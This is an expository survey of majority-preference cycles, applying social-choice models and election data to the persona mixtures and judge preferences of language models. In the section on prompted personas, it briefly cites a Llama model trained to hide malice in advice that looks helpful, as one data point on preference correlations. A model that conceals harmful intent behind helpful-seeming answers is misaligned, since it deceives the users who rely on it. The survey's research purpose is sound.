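Impartial culture assumes that personas have no tendency to agree. The Mallows model instead starts from a reference ranking and makes other rankings less likely the more they differ from it. The probability of a ranking is proportional to exp(−ρd), where d is the number of swaps between neighbouring options needed to turn the reference ranking into that ranking, and ρ controls how strongly the rankings agree. When ρ is zero, the model is the same as impartial culture.

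Suppose the reference ranking is abc and each adjacent swap away from it halves a ranking's probability. Then abc has probability 8/21, acb and bac have 4/21 each, bca and cab have 2/21 each, and cba has 1/21. Three personas drawn from this distribution produce a cycle about 3.1% of the time, compared with 5.6% under impartial culture.

Adding personas makes cycles more common under impartial culture, where no option has an advantage and the chance of a cycle rises towards 8.77%. It makes them rarer in the Mallows example, where a has an average advantage over b and c, and b has one over c. With 101 equally weighted personas, these advantages almost always decide the majorities, and fewer than one mixture in a thousand contains a cycle. Caizergues, Durand and colleagues (2025), in *Probability of a Condorcet Winner for Large Electorates*, note that the probability that the reference ranking's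 first option is the overall winner tends to one as the number of voters grows.

Agreement that doesn't follow the Mallows model can also make cycles less likely. Feld and Grofman cite 1969 simulations by Richard Niemi in which a transitive majority became more likely as the share of voters with single-peaked rankings along a shared line rose. Partial agreement on the line reduced the risk of a cycle but didn't rule one out.

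Tsetlin and colleagues proved that impartial culture is a worst case under certain conditions. Of all populations whose majority relation over three options is transitive, with ties allowed, it gives the highest probability of a cycle in a very large sample of voters. For personas, the population would be the wide range of characters a model could have acquired, and the sample would be the characters in its mixture.

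As explained earlier, cycles can persist in very large samples from such a population only if all three pairs are tied. If everyone has a strict ranking, every pair is tied exactly when each ranking has the same weight as its reverse. Let abc and cba have a weight of u each, bca and acb a weight of v each, and cab and bac a weight of w each. The correlations between the steps of the cycle are then 4u − 1, 4v − 1 and 4w − 1, and the limiting probability of a cycle is

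1/4 + [arcsin(4u − 1) + arcsin(4v − 1) + arcsin(4w − 1)] / 2π.

Equal weights of 1/6 give the usual 8.77%. If u, v and w are 25%, 15% and 10%, the probability is 8.2%. If they are 40%, 5% and 5%, it falls to 5.7%, because most voters rank the options in one of two opposite orders. Tsetlin and colleagues also show that letting voters be indifferent between two of the options can't raise the probability above that of impartial culture. They cite simulations by Jones and colleagues that gave about 5.6% for a million voters when rankings could include ties.

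The theorem covers only three options and the limit of very large samples. Tsetlin and colleagues conjecture that it also holds for more than three options. The theorem excludes populations with a cyclic majority relation, since a large sample from such a population reproduces the cycle.

That exclusion is reasonable when studying how chance creates cycles in an electorate, but for a language model it would assume an answer to the main question. When a researcher samples answers from a model, the persona mixture is the population, and its majority preferences may themselves form a cycle. If the mixture is unknown, the risk of a cycle could therefore be higher than 8.77%.

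Sauermann found the distribution of rankings that makes an overall winner least likely, for any odd number of voters and any number of options. Each voter draws a ranking, with equal probability, from the rotations of a single order, such as ABC, BCA and CAB for three options. With three voters and three options, there is no overall winner 2/9 of the time, four times the rate under impartial culture. This corrects William Gehrlein's claim that cycles are most likely when every pair of options is evenly balanced, because with 50 options, a voter drawing from the rotations prefers the first option to the second with a probability of 98%.

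*Some Remarks on the Probability of Cycles* (List 2001) shows that a slight but systematic departure from impartial culture makes the probability of a cycle approach zero or one as the number of voters grows. If a little weight moves from cab to abc, a and b both gain an advantage over c, so a cycle becomes less and less likely as voters are added. If equal amounts of weight instead move from cba, acb and bac to their reverses, the majorities for a over b, b over c and c over a all become more likely, and that cycle becomes almost certain.

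List considers the first outcome more typical because it occurs under weaker conditions on the weights. A large sample under impartial culture contains nearly equal shares of the six rankings, with small random deviations that favour no particular direction. The arcsine formula therefore also gives the share of such deviations from equal weights that lead to a cycle, which is about 8.8%. The other 91.2% lead to a ranking.

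### Many responses and few options

Two recent results seem to conflict. Liu and colleagues prove that a large enough set of responses from a language model will almost certainly contain a cycle, even if each person who compares them ranks them consistently. Barbaro and Kurella (discussed below) find almost no cycles in hundreds of elections.

Liu and colleagues study people who rank responses to help developers train a model, but the mathematics is the same for equally weighted personas. They assume every person's ranking comes from the Luce model, in which each response has a positive weight λ. A person chooses their favourite with probabilities proportional to the weights, then chooses the next in the same way from those that remain, and so on. Impartial culture is the special case in which all the weights are equal.

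If there are at least three people and all the weights lie between two fixed positive limits, the chance of at least one cycle among n responses is at least 1 − c₁exp(−c₂n). The positive constants c₁ and c₂ depend on the number of people and the limits on the weights, but not on n.

The case of three people shows why this happens. For responses a, b and c, the chance that their majorities form a cycle is

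12(λₐλ_bλ_c)² / [(λₐ + λ_b + λ_c)³(λₐ + λ_b)(λ_b + λ_c)(λₐ + λ_c)].

The chance that three responses form a cycle is 1/18 if their weights are equal and about 2.5% if the weights are 4, 2 and 1. If no weight is more than twice another, the chance is at least 1/24. A list of 300 responses contains 100 separate sets of three, which are independent under the Luce model. With the same limit on the weights, the chance that none of these sets is cyclic is at most (23/24)^100, or about 1.4%. The chance of avoiding every cycle shrinks exponentially as more responses are added.

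Stronger agreement about quality can make the required list much longer. If three responses have weights of 100, 10 and 1, the chance of a cycle among them is only about 1 in 14,000. Adding people also makes cycles less likely when the list is fixed and the weights differ. In the Luce model, each person is more likely to prefer the response with the larger weight, so the majority in a large enough group almost certainly ranks the responses by weight. Liu and colleagues instead hold the number of people fixed and let the number of responses grow.

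They conclude that reward models, which give each response a single score during training, can't fully capture human preferences. This follows because their definition requires the score to match every pairwise majority, which even one cycle among thousands of responses makes impossible. A score can still match nearly all the majorities, as in the example of 50 options with one reversed majority. The theorem shows that perfect agreement is unlikely on a long list, but doesn't measure how much a reward model would get wrong.

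The election evidence, by contrast, has many voters and few options. In *On the prevalence of Condorcet's paradox*, Barbaro and Kurella (2025) analysed surveys of 424,413 people about 253 national elections in 59 countries. Respondents rated up to nine parties or candidates on an 11-point scale from dislike to like. Barbaro and Kurella turned the ratings into rankings, allowing ties, and calculated the majority preference for each pair.

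A cycle prevented an overall winner in only one of the 41 presidential elections, Peru's in 2011, and in none of the 212 parliamentary elections. The Peruvian result was fragile. When Barbaro and Kurella resampled the respondents 10,000 times, about 74% of the samples gave a transitive result. When they weighted the survey to correct for underrepresented groups of voters, the cycle disappeared.

They also checked for cycles among losing parties. Five of the 8,099 sets of three parties or candidates (0.06%) were cyclic. If respondents had ranked the options at random, about 710 sets would have been cyclic.

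Cycles appear to be rare mainly because voters' rankings share a structure. People gave lower ratings to parties further from their own position on a left-right scale, and they ranked a centrist party last less often than the parties on either side of it. Most electorates were not strictly single-peaked, and in 49% of elections Barbaro and Kurella needed three dimensions to describe the ratings. The shared structure was still enough to prevent nearly all cycles.

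The Dutch election of 2017 shows how a cycle can be hard to produce even when the results are close. Among the 938 respondents, the centrist party D66 beat the conservative VVD by 342 to 327, and the VVD beat the left-wing GroenLinks by 376 to 368. Reversing both results while D66 still beat GroenLinks would create a cycle. But people who prefer GroenLinks to the VVD usually also prefer D66 to the VVD, so adding more of them would help reverse the second result while strengthening the first. Only about 5% of respondents ranked the three parties in the order GroenLinks, VVD, D66, which would help reverse both.

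The surveys can't show how often cycles occur on much longer lists. A national election in this dataset has an average of about 32 sets of three parties, whereas a list of 50 options has 19,600 sets of three. If 0.06% of those were also cyclic, the list would contain about 12 cyclic triples. Cycles could therefore be rare in elections but common on long lists of responses, even if the rate per triple is the same.

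Adding options can make an overall winner less likely even when preferences have a clear structure. *Consistent Probabilistic Social Choice* (2015) cites simulations by Brandt and Seedig with 15 voters who preferred options closer to their own position in a space of policies. An overall winner existed 98% of the time with three options, but only 59% of the time with 50. In numbers of voters and options, a test that asks a model with a few personas to compare dozens of jokes is closer to those simulations than to a national election.

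## What do repeated choices by language models show?

The rates for random mixtures depend on assumptions about which personas a model has. To find out how real models choose, Chawla and colleagues gave each of seven language models tens of thousands of forced choices. They concluded that no single ranking could explain the answers and that a mixture of rankings often could. Their results count against a single ranking with the same kind of noise for every option, but they support personas less strongly and don't measure how often majority cycles occur.

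### Four lists of fifty options

Two of the tasks were subjective and two were factual, with 50 options each. In one subjective task, the model compared jokes. In the other, it chose which of two people to sacrifice, using descriptions from the Moral Machine, an online experiment about what a self-driving car should do when it can't avoid hitting someone. The people included an executive and a pregnant woman, and some descriptions included whether the person was crossing legally. The factual tasks were to pick which of two US cities has more people and which of two radioactive isotopes has the longer half-life.

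Fifty options make 1,225 pairs. Each model chose from every pair in four wordings and both orders, with random letters labelling the options. All seven models are open-weight, meaning anyone can download them. They have 7 to 35 billion parameters and each ran on one or two graphics processors, so the results may not carry over to much larger commercial models.

### Testing for one noisy ranking

If a model had a single ranking and the same kind of noise for every option, its choice probabilities would satisfy strong stochastic transitivity. Chawla and colleagues therefore measured how far the choices fell short of this condition.

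They first sorted the options by the average share of comparisons that each one won, known as its Borda count. For any three options a, b and c in that order, the shortfall is how far p(a,c) falls below the larger of p(a,b) and p(b,c), or zero if it doesn't fall below it. If p(a,b) is 0.70, p(b,c) is 0.80 and p(a,c) is 0.65, the shortfall is 0.15. They averaged the shortfall over all 19,600 sets of three to get one figure for each model and task.

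Sampling error alone would produce some shortfall, even in a model with one ranking. To estimate how much, the researchers fitted a curve that predicts each choice probability from the gap between the two options' Borda counts. The curve could take any shape as long as it started at one half and never fell as the gap grew. They used it to simulate the whole experiment 1,000 times and compared the simulated shortfalls with the real one.

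The real shortfall was significantly larger than in the simulations in nearly all cases, and it stayed larger within each combination of wording and order. The median excess across the eight combinations ranged from 0.0002 for Qwen 3.6 35B on city populations to 0.092 for OLMo 3 7B on the Moral Machine. For OLMo, p(a,c) fell short by about nine percentage points more, on average, than sampling error would explain.

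Temperature is unlikely to be the cause. When a model answers one fixed prompt immediately, a default temperature other than 1 changes the size of the choice probabilities but not their order, so it can make a shortfall larger or smaller but can't create one.

However, the simulated baseline is an approximation, because it uses the gap between two Borda counts in place of the gap between the options' underlying scores. This works best when the scores are close together. Suppose 50 options have Bradley-Terry scores one point apart. The higher option in every neighbouring pair then wins 73% of the time, but the gap in Borda counts is about a quarter smaller for the top two options than for neighbours in the middle of the list. One curve can't fit both exactly, even though a single ranking produced all the choices. This kind of error matters most where the measured excess is tiny, as it is for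 Qwen 3.6 35B on city populations.

The paper gives conflicting figures for the share of triples that violate the condition. For DeepSeek-R1 14B on city populations, the average is 5.7% in the main text and 42% in an appendix, with no explanation of the difference. The size of the excess is therefore a more reliable measure than the share of violations.

### Shortfalls and majority cycles

Choices can violate strong stochastic transitivity without forming a majority cycle. In the snack experiment discussed earlier, choices violated the condition, but the majorities formed a ranking. The shortfall can be almost as large as 0.5 without a cycle, for example if a always beats b, b always beats c, and a beats c only 51% of the time.

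The measure can also miss a cycle. Suppose a beats c with probability 0.60, c beats b with 0.55 and b beats a with 0.55. The average win rates are 52.5% for a, 50% for b and 47.5% for c, so the Borda order is a, b, c. In that order, p(a,b) and p(b,c) are both 0.45, and p(a,c) is 0.60. The shortfall is zero even though the majorities form a cycle. This happens because the test sorts the options by average win rate, and some cycles run in the opposite direction to that order.

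Chawla and colleagues describe one cycle in a model's pooled answers. On the Moral Machine, GPT-OSS 20B chose to sacrifice a male athlete rather than a male executive, and the executive rather than an old woman, but strongly favoured sacrificing the old woman over the athlete. Chawla and colleagues report no rate of majority cycles for any model, so we can't compare their results with the 8.77% expected under impartial culture.

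### Single rankings that fail the test

Chawla and colleagues write that their test rules out every "random utility model", by which they mean any model in which each option has a fixed score plus independent noise from the same distribution. The term usually covers any model in which the options' values vary at random and the chooser picks the option with the higher value. A mixture of rankings is a random utility model in this broader sense.

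The narrower definition leaves out a simple alternative, in which a model has one ranking but is more certain about some options than others. A Thurstone model, named after the psychologist Louis Thurstone, can represent this. It draws each option's value from a bell curve with its own mean and variance. The choice probability is

p(a,b) = Φ((μₐ − μ_b) / √(σₐ² + σ_b²)),

where μ is an option's mean, σ is its standard deviation and Φ is the bell-curve function used earlier. Option a beats b exactly when its mean is higher, so the majority relation is always a ranking.

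Suppose the values of a, b and c have means of 3, 1.5 and 0 and standard deviations of 1, 1 and 5. This might describe three cities if a model has detailed information about the first two and little about the third. Then a beats b with probability 0.86, b beats c with probability 0.62, and a beats c with probability 0.72. Strong stochastic transitivity would require a to beat c with probability at least 0.86, so there is a shortfall of 0.14 even though the model has one ranking and no second persona.

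Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Utility Engineering*, fitted this kind of Thurstone model to language model choices. Chawla and colleagues cite that work as an example of the single-ranking approach they reject, but their test can't reject a Thurstone model unless all its variances are equal.

### Fitting a mixture

In the second part of the analysis, the researchers fitted the mixture of Bradley-Terry choosers described earlier, in which each component has its own scores and rate of coin flips. Each component corresponds to a graded persona. They allowed up to five components and used a prior, an assumption made before seeing the data, that favours putting the weight on few of them.

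They summarize the result as an effective number of components. If the weights are π₁, π₂ and so on, the effective number is

exp(−Σ πₖ ln πₖ).

It equals 1 if one component has all the weight and 3 if three components share it equally. Weights of 59%, 26% and 15% give about 2.6, because the third component counts for less than a full one.

The table gives the effective number for each model and task, followed in brackets by the excess shortfall from the single-ranking test. An asterisk means the fitting procedure did not settle reliably.

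| Model | Moral Machine | Half-lives | Jokes | City populations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 14B | 4.89 (0.078) | 4.08 (0.021) | 1.64* (0.024) | 2.99 (0.017) |
| GPT-OSS 20B | 3.86 (0.026) | 1.99 (0.019) | 2.00 (0.012) | 2.18 (0.017) |
| Gemma 3 12B | 1.93 (0.086) | 1.00 (0.041) | 1.00 (0.028) | 1.00 (0.024) |
| Gemma 4 31B | 1.00 (0.033) | 1.00 (0.031) | 3.12 (0.011) | 1.00 (0.011) |
| OLMo 3 7B | 2.43 (0.092) | 1.00 (0.077) | 3.49* (0.058) | 4.86 (0.063) |
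| Qwen 2.5 14B | 2.81* (0.039) | 4.48 (0.055) | 1.88 (0.038) | 3.03 (0.030) |
| Qwen 3.6 35B | 2.85 (0.086) | 2.97* (not given) | 1.00 (0.017) | 1.11 (0.0002) |

Most fits have more than one component, which is the paper's main evidence for several rankings within one model. But eight of the 28 fits have an effective number of components of 1.00, and the choices in all eight cases still fail the test for a single ranking. A single Bradley-Terry component can't violate strong stochastic transitivity, with or without coin flips, so in these cases the fitted mixture doesn't explain the inconsistency it was meant to. Gemma 4 31B on the Moral Machine is one example, and OLMo 3 7B on half-lives is a clearer one because it has the largest excess of any model on a factual task.

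The number of components is also a poor guide to the size of the excess. DeepSeek-R1 14B has about four components on half-lives but a much smaller excess than OLMo 3 7B, which has one. Something other than a mixture of rankings, such as unequal uncertainty about the options, must account for part of the pattern.

At the other extreme, the fits for DeepSeek-R1 14B on the Moral Machine and OLMo 3 7B on city populations come close to the maximum of five components, with weight spread almost evenly over all of them. A higher limit might have produced more components, so we can't tell from these figures how many distinct rankings the models have.

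Temperature matters more here than in the single-ranking test. It acts on the probabilities after the personas have been mixed, so if a model's default temperature isn't 1, its choice probabilities may differ from those of the original mixture. That would distort the fitted weights and scores.

### Moral preferences and factual confusion

The Moral Machine results are the easiest to interpret as different sets of values. Chawla and colleagues fitted the same mixture to human answers from the original experiment and found three components. The largest, with 59% of the weight, protects children and pregnant women and sacrifices executives and criminals. The second, with 26%, does roughly the opposite and protects law-abiding people of high status, such as doctors and executives. The third, with 15%, has no clear relation to the single ranking fitted to Gemma 4 31B.

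Many different people gave the human answers, so a split between components is unsurprising. The split also shows how a majority can hide a minority with nearly opposite preferences. The 59% component would be certain to determine the majority choice in every pair if it picked its preferred person at least 85% of the time in each.

Gemma 4 31B's ranking resembles the largest human component, with a rank correlation of 0.68 (1 would mean identical order and 0 no relation). Gemma 3 12B, an older and smaller model from the same family, has two main components, and neither matches either of the two largest human ones. In one of its components, the model spares pregnant women but sacrifices children in strollers. The two Gemma models' overall rankings have a correlation of only 0.06.

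Comparing models' overall rankings can also mislead. Qwen 3.6 35B and GPT-OSS 20B rank the Moral Machine options similarly overall, but some of their components disagree. DeepSeek-R1 14B and GPT-OSS 20B rank them differently overall, but some of their components agree. If the components are real, a user might get similar advice from two models whose overall rankings differ.

The factual tasks need another interpretation, because values shouldn't affect which city a model judges to be larger. Four of the seven models still had several components on city populations. Much of the disagreement between DeepSeek-R1 14B's components was about particular cities. Denver is the 19th largest city in the United States, but two components, with a combined weight of 41%, ranked it third, almost level with New York, while the component with the most weight ranked it 41st. Qwen 2.5 14B had a similar problem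 with Louisville.

Chawla and colleagues call this structured confusion and distinguish it from the variety of values they see in the moral task. Two such components count as different personas in the sense used here, but a model that sometimes overestimates Denver hasn't changed character in the ordinary sense. Large uncertainty about one city could produce nearly the same choices.

A small number of components would also represent this kind of confusion poorly. Suppose a model is unsure about ten cities and its mistakes are independent. If each city has one correct and one mistaken position, the model's answers come from up to 1,024 different rankings. A fit with at most five components would have to group unrelated mistakes. The same could happen in the moral task if a model varied in how it judged individual people but didn't have a few coherent moral outlooks.

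### Prediction and recovery

For 50 options, a single Bradley-Terry ranking has 49 adjustable scores, because only the differences between scores matter. A mixture with five components has 254 adjustable numbers: 245 scores, five rates of coin flipping and four independent weights. With so many more numbers to adjust, the mixture will usually fit the existing data better even if the extra components mean nothing.

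To check for overfitting, the researchers divided the pairs of options into five groups. They fitted the models to four groups and predicted the choices in the fifth, repeating this until each group had been the test once. All the answers about a pair stayed in the same group, so the models were always tested on pairs that hadn't been used to fit them. The mixture matched or outperformed a single ranking in most cases, with or without coin flips, so overfitting is unlikely to explain all of its advantage.

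The gains were largest on the Moral Machine and half-lives, and small or absent on jokes and city populations. Chawla and colleagues attribute this to nearly single-component fits on the last two tasks, but their own estimates contradict that explanation. Five of the seven models have an effective number of components above 1.6 on jokes, and OLMo 3 7B has one of the highest of all on city populations. In those cases, the extra components may improve little on the predictions of a single ranking.

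The comparison also included only two alternatives to the mixture, and both were single rankings with uniform noise. A Thurstone model with unequal variances, or a model that allows genuinely circular preferences, might have predicted the held-out choices as well as the mixture did. The mixture's better predictions show that the simplest single-ranking models leave something out, but many other models could supply it.

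The researchers also tested whether their method could recover known components from simulated data. With one component, it recovered the scores almost perfectly. With five, the correlation between the true and estimated scores was still 0.95 in the example they show, though the errors were larger for components with little weight. Recovery failed when many components had similar scores, or when the answers were mostly coin flips. The main text describes recovery as reliable for up to four components, but the simulations in the appendix used one, two, three or five.

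These simulations all generated their data from a Bradley-Terry mixture. They show that the method can find components when a mixture produced the data, but they don't show how many it would find if the data came from one ranking with unequal noise. This matters because pairwise counts don't record which answers belong together. The fitted model draws a new component for every comparison, so the data don't directly show that the same component produced any two answers.

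Chawla and colleagues acknowledge part of this problem. They say that their method can't separate several components from noise that is correlated across options, which would occur if a passing change in the model's answers affected similar options together. They also say that their formula for turning scores into choices could be more flexible to account for influences such as option order, and that nobody has independently validated the components. They suggest checking whether the components match themes in the models' written reasoning or patterns in their internal activity.

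### Fewer cycles in larger models

In earlier work, Mazeika and colleagues interpreted similar data as evidence for a single set of preferences. They asked 23 models to choose between pairs drawn from 500 possible outcomes, such as receiving a kayak, a 10% fall in global poverty and an asteroid striking the Earth. The models, from 2023 and 2024, included GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet. The researchers usually asked each question ten times in each option order, at a temperature of 1, and combined the answers from both orders.

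Mazeika and colleagues sampled sets of three outcomes and estimated how often the models' preferences formed a cycle. The rate fell sharply as the models' scores rose on MMLU, a broad multiple-choice exam, and dropped below 1% for the largest models. A single Thurstone ranking also predicted choices more accurately for more capable models. They concluded that language models develop coherent values as they grow. The appendix they cite for the cycle count covers other robustness checks but not how they treated ties or near-even choices.

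This result doesn't contradict the later findings, because strong stochastic transitivity can fail often even when cycles are rare. The options also differed. Almost any persona would rank a fall in poverty above an asteroid impact, whereas two jokes may be nearly equal in quality. Cycles are less likely when the options differ widely in value, as the calculations with unequal response weights showed.

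A long list of outcomes can also contain many cycles even when the rate is low. Five hundred outcomes form about 20.7 million sets of three, so a rate just under 1% would mean roughly 200,000 cyclic sets.

The decline with scale has at least two possible explanations. Larger models' preferences may be more consistent from one answer to the next. Larger models may also have fewer near-ties, which produce many false cycles in small samples. Mazeika and colleagues found that larger models were more decisive, so fewer near-ties probably explain some of the decline.

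The way Mazeika and colleagues treat option order helps explain some of the remaining close choices. GPT-4o picked whichever option came first when choosing between $3,000 and a car. It chose the money in both orders when the sum was $10,000, and the car when it was $1,000. Mazeika and colleagues interpret the order-dependent choice as indifference. Treating such cases as even splits made the models' other choices easier to predict, which supports that interpretation.

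Model size did not reliably predict the excess in the experiments by Chawla and colleagues. Qwen 3.6 35B, the largest of their seven models, had the smallest excess on city populations but one of the largest on the Moral Machine.

### Cycles among model judges

Researchers have studied cycles most often in models that act as judges. A judge compares two answers to the same question, usually written by other models, and picks the better one. Developers use these comparisons to rank models, so a cycle can make the ranking depend on which models they compare.

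Xu, Ruis and colleagues (2025), in *Investigating Non-Transitivity in LLM-as-a-Judge*, compared models' answers to instructions from the AlpacaEval benchmark. They calculated the judge's preference from its token probabilities, averaged over both orders of presenting the answers. For each set of three models, they measured the share of instructions on which the judge's preferences were intransitive. Jahan, Iqbal and Ray Choudhury (2026), in *LFQA-HP-1M*, used long answers to open-ended questions. They asked each judge about each pair of answers three times at a temperature of 0, took the most common verdict and looked for cycles of three.

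Other studies count groups of options that contain a cycle. Gupta and Kumar, in *Diagnosing LLM Judge Reliability*, report the average violation rate and the share of documents in a summary-evaluation dataset that have at least one cycle of three. Liu, Chen and Yan (2026), in *Close and Sort*, took groups of seven models with similar abilities and treated each of five questions as a vote on which model in each pair was better.

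| Study | Judge | What the researchers counted | Rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Xu and colleagues | GPT-4-Turbo | Instructions with intransitive preferences among three answers | 4.0% to 8.5% |
| Xu and colleagues | GPT-3.5-Turbo | The same | 20.9% to 22.9% |
| Jahan and colleagues | GPT-4o | Cycles among three answers to a question | 4.7% |
| Jahan and colleagues | Llama 4 Scout | The same | 12.2% |
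| Jahan and colleagues | Gemini 2.5 Flash | The same | 15.3% |
| Gupta and Kumar | Several | Average violation rate | 0.8% to 4.1% |
| Gupta and Kumar | Several | Documents with at least one cycle of three | 33% to 67% |
| Liu, Chen and Yan | Ten judges | Groups of seven models with at least one cycle of three | 34.7% |

The last column mixes different kinds of rate, and the difference can be large. In the two rows for Gupta and Kumar, the average violation rate is a few percent, but more than half the documents contain a cycle. The 34.7% in the last row isn't a rate per set of three options, because each group of seven options contains 35 such sets.

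Even the rates for sets of three may have different denominators. Jahan and colleagues call a set untestable if one answer wins both of the first two comparisons, because the third comparison then can't complete a cycle. If they exclude untestable sets, their rates are higher than the share of cyclic sets among all sets. For a judge that decided every comparison by a coin flip, the exclusion would raise the rate from 25% to 33%.

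The rate for GPT-3.5-Turbo is close to the 25% expected from coin flips. Xu and colleagues suggest that this judge couldn't tell good answers from better ones and relied on biases such as favoring an answer for its position. GPT-4-Turbo was more consistent, and its rate was highest when the three models it compared were of similar quality. Near-ties would produce both patterns, with or without personas.

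When Xu and colleagues averaged GPT-4-Turbo's preferences over all the instructions and both answer orders, they found no majority cycle among the 20 models they compared. A few cycles appeared when they asked only once, with the answers in random order. GPT-4-Turbo's preferences could therefore be circular on individual instructions even though its overall majorities formed a ranking.

In *Close and Sort*, the cycles came from pooling questions. The judge gave every answer a quality score, and the higher score won each comparison. Scores for a single question can't form a cycle, but majorities across five questions can. This is Condorcet's paradox within one judge's evaluations, with questions as the voters instead of personas. The share of groups with a cycle ranged from 22% to 41%, depending on which seven models were in the group. This shows how readily consistent rankings can combine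 into cycles when the options are close in quality, but the variation comes from the questions and would remain if the judge always answered as the same persona.

None of these studies of judges attributes its cycles to personas. Most looked for cycles to assess or improve rankings of models, and they didn't test whether a judge's repeated answers to one question came from several consistent rankings. Such a test is hardly possible at a temperature of 0, because repeated answers are nearly always the same.

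## How likely are cycles with the personas that language models display?

Whether a particular model's personas produce cycles depends on how much the personas disagree, how the weight is divided among them, and how reliably each one picks the option it ranks higher, so we can't infer it from the cycle rates for random mixtures. Researchers have measured something related to each of these factors, but in different models and on different tasks, so any estimate has to combine their results with assumptions.

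### How far personas disagree

Gilg and colleagues offered Gemma 3 27B, an open-weight model, two tasks at a time and recorded which one it chose to do. The tasks came from a pool of 6,000 that included everyday requests, competition maths and harmful requests. They then used the choices to fit a separate score for each task under each persona.

To get a varied set of personas, the researchers first ran fifteen persona prompts, plus the model with no persona prompt, on 500 of the tasks. They then grouped the personas with similar scores and took one from each group. The final seven were the Assistant (the model with no persona prompt), a mathematician, a strategist, a slacker, a contrarian, an evil character and Aura, an AI that believes it has subjective experience.

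The correlations between the Assistant's scores and those of the other personas range from −0.146, with the evil persona, to about 0.45. The correlation is 0.51 between the mathematician and the strategist, and −0.27 between the slacker and the evil persona. Measurement noise, which could make personas look less alike than they are, seems to be small. With only the prompt "You are a helpful assistant", the model's scores on 200 tasks had a correlation of 0.975 with those from the unprompted model.

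We can convert these correlations into a rough cycle rate. Suppose the personas' scores follow a joint normal distribution and each persona always picks the task with the higher score. Two personas with correlation r then disagree on a fraction arccos(r)/π of task pairs. For the last column of the table, we add a third persona whose scores are unrelated to those of the other two, and we weight all three equally.

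| Two personas | Correlation | Pairs they disagree on | Sets of three they rank in opposite orders | Sets of three with a cycle after adding a third persona |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematician, strategist | 0.51 | 33% | 7% | 3.1% |
| Unrelated personas | 0 | 50% | 17% | 5.6% |
| Assistant, evil | −0.146 | 55% | 20% | 6.1% |
| Slacker, evil | −0.27 | 59% | 24% | 6.5% |

Three equally weighted personas produce a cycle only if their preference orders are rotations of one another, so any two of them must disagree on exactly two of the three pairs. The mathematician and the strategist disagree on exactly two pairs less often than unrelated personas do, but often enough that cycles still occur at more than half the usual rate. Opposed preferences raise the rate only a little, because they also make exactly opposite orders more common, and those cancel out, so they can't form a cycle. The rate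 should be lower if the third persona partly agreed with both of the others.

No weights could produce a cycle if the personas differed in only one trait and that trait affected their scores linearly, but this condition also looks doubtful for these personas. When Gilg and colleagues summarized the differences between all sixteen sets of scores, the two most important dimensions together accounted for only 52% of the variation. Some of the rest is measurement error, but a single trait is unlikely to explain most of the disagreement.

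Prompted personas don't show which personas a model displays when nobody asks for one. The prompts also set some of the tastes that the researchers then measured. For example, the mathematician's prompt describes someone who loves proofs and has no patience for creative writing. A random sample of answers given without persona prompts might contain much less disagreement, or disagreement about other things.

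A persona can also come from training rather than a prompt. Gilg and colleagues also tested versions of Llama 3.1 8B that other researchers had trained to play particular characters. One, trained to hide malice in advice that looks helpful, had a correlation of −0.14 with the ordinary assistant version, almost the same as the evil persona's correlation with Gemma's Assistant.

Other evidence suggests that prompts change a model's values less than this. *When Do LLM Preferences Predict Downstream Behavior?* (2026) cites a 2025 study by Lee and colleagues, who found that models' value orientations remained stable under diverse persona prompts. Both findings may be right, because a prompt could change which tasks a model picks while leaving its broader values much the same. The amount of disagreement therefore depends on the options as well as the personas.

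### How the weight is spread

A base model has been trained to predict text but not yet to act as an assistant. Kang, Wright and colleagues (2026), in *Pretrained Persona Mixture Models and Tandem Models for Human Simulation*, describe base models as mixtures of personas. In their account, a base model in effect picks a speaker who fits the conversation so far and then writes what that speaker would say. Many speakers fit a short conversation, so the mixture is broad. Instruction tuning, the further training that turns a base model into an assistant, is meant to produce a single consistent voice whose personality hardly depends on the conversation.

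To test this account, they compared the base and instruction-tuned versions of seven models on five collections of dialogue. For each conversation, a model wrote eight versions of the human speaker's next turn. The researchers also measured how well each model predicted its own text and what people had actually written. Base models predicted both about equally well. Instruction-tuned models predicted their own text very well and the human text much less well, which means that they used a narrower range of language than people do.

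This is only indirect evidence about preferences. An instruction-tuned model may write more uniformly because one persona has most of the weight, or because all its personas have learned the same polite style. Two personas that sound alike could still disagree about which joke is funnier, and one persona could express the same preference in many ways.

Kang and colleagues also explain why a short persona description doesn't isolate a single persona. A few demographic traits fit many people, so two runs from the same description may fill in the remaining traits differently. A base model prompted only with the description "retired teacher" is still a mixture of personas, and its pooled answers could form a cycle. Kang and colleagues recommend using a long life story to narrow the mixture to approximately one person.

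In *The Chameleon's Limit*, Xiao, Zhang and colleagues (2026) studied attempts to create variety through prompts. They wrote 1,144 personas from combinations of 26 attributes, such as age, country, political views and hobbies, and gave them to eight instruction-tuned models. Playing each persona, the models rated 44 statements about its personality and 131 moral scenarios on five-point scales. The researchers compared the personality ratings with those of 2,058 people.

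They call the result persona collapse because personas that should have differed often gave similar answers. With Qwen3 4B, all 1,144 personas gave identical ratings to 17 of the 131 moral scenarios. Personas' political views explained no more than 0.5% of the variation in their moral ratings in any model. The amount of collapse also depended on the task. CoSER-Llama-8B, a model trained for role-play, chose the middle rating for 84% of the personality statements but used almost the whole scale for the moral scenarios.

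Collapse could make cycles less or more likely. If every prompt leads to the same ranking, the model has one persona and can't produce a cycle. But in seven of the eight models, the personality ratings were more clustered than the human ones. A few separate clusters can produce a cycle, while a broad spread around a central persona can't, because of the earlier result on symmetric traits.

Xiao and colleagues measured ratings of separate items rather than choices between options. They also set how often each persona appeared, because they ran every prompt. So neither they nor Kang and colleagues measured the weights that a model gives to different preference rankings when it answers without a persona prompt.

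### How decided each persona is

Abels, Fernández Domingos and Lenaerts (2026) estimated preferences and reliability separately in *Jointly Modeling Preferences and Imperfect Decision-Making in Large Language Models*. They prompted models with 24 preference profiles and had them play three games in which a player's own gain can conflict with the good of the group or the environment.

Their model of each player has one set of numbers for what the player values and another for how the player turns those values into actions. The second set includes decision precision, which plays the same role as the size of the score gaps in a graded persona. It also includes a number that allows for lapses, which are choices unrelated to the player's values and resemble the coin flips in the mixture that Chawla and colleagues fitted. The model predicted new choices better when it allowed for imperfect decisions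 than when it assumed that the player always planned optimally.

This supports treating prompted personas as graded. But we can't infer from it how often a persona would pick its preferred option in a single forced choice, because the imperfections that Abels and colleagues modelled also include looking only one step ahead and repeating earlier moves, which don't affect a one-off choice between two jokes.

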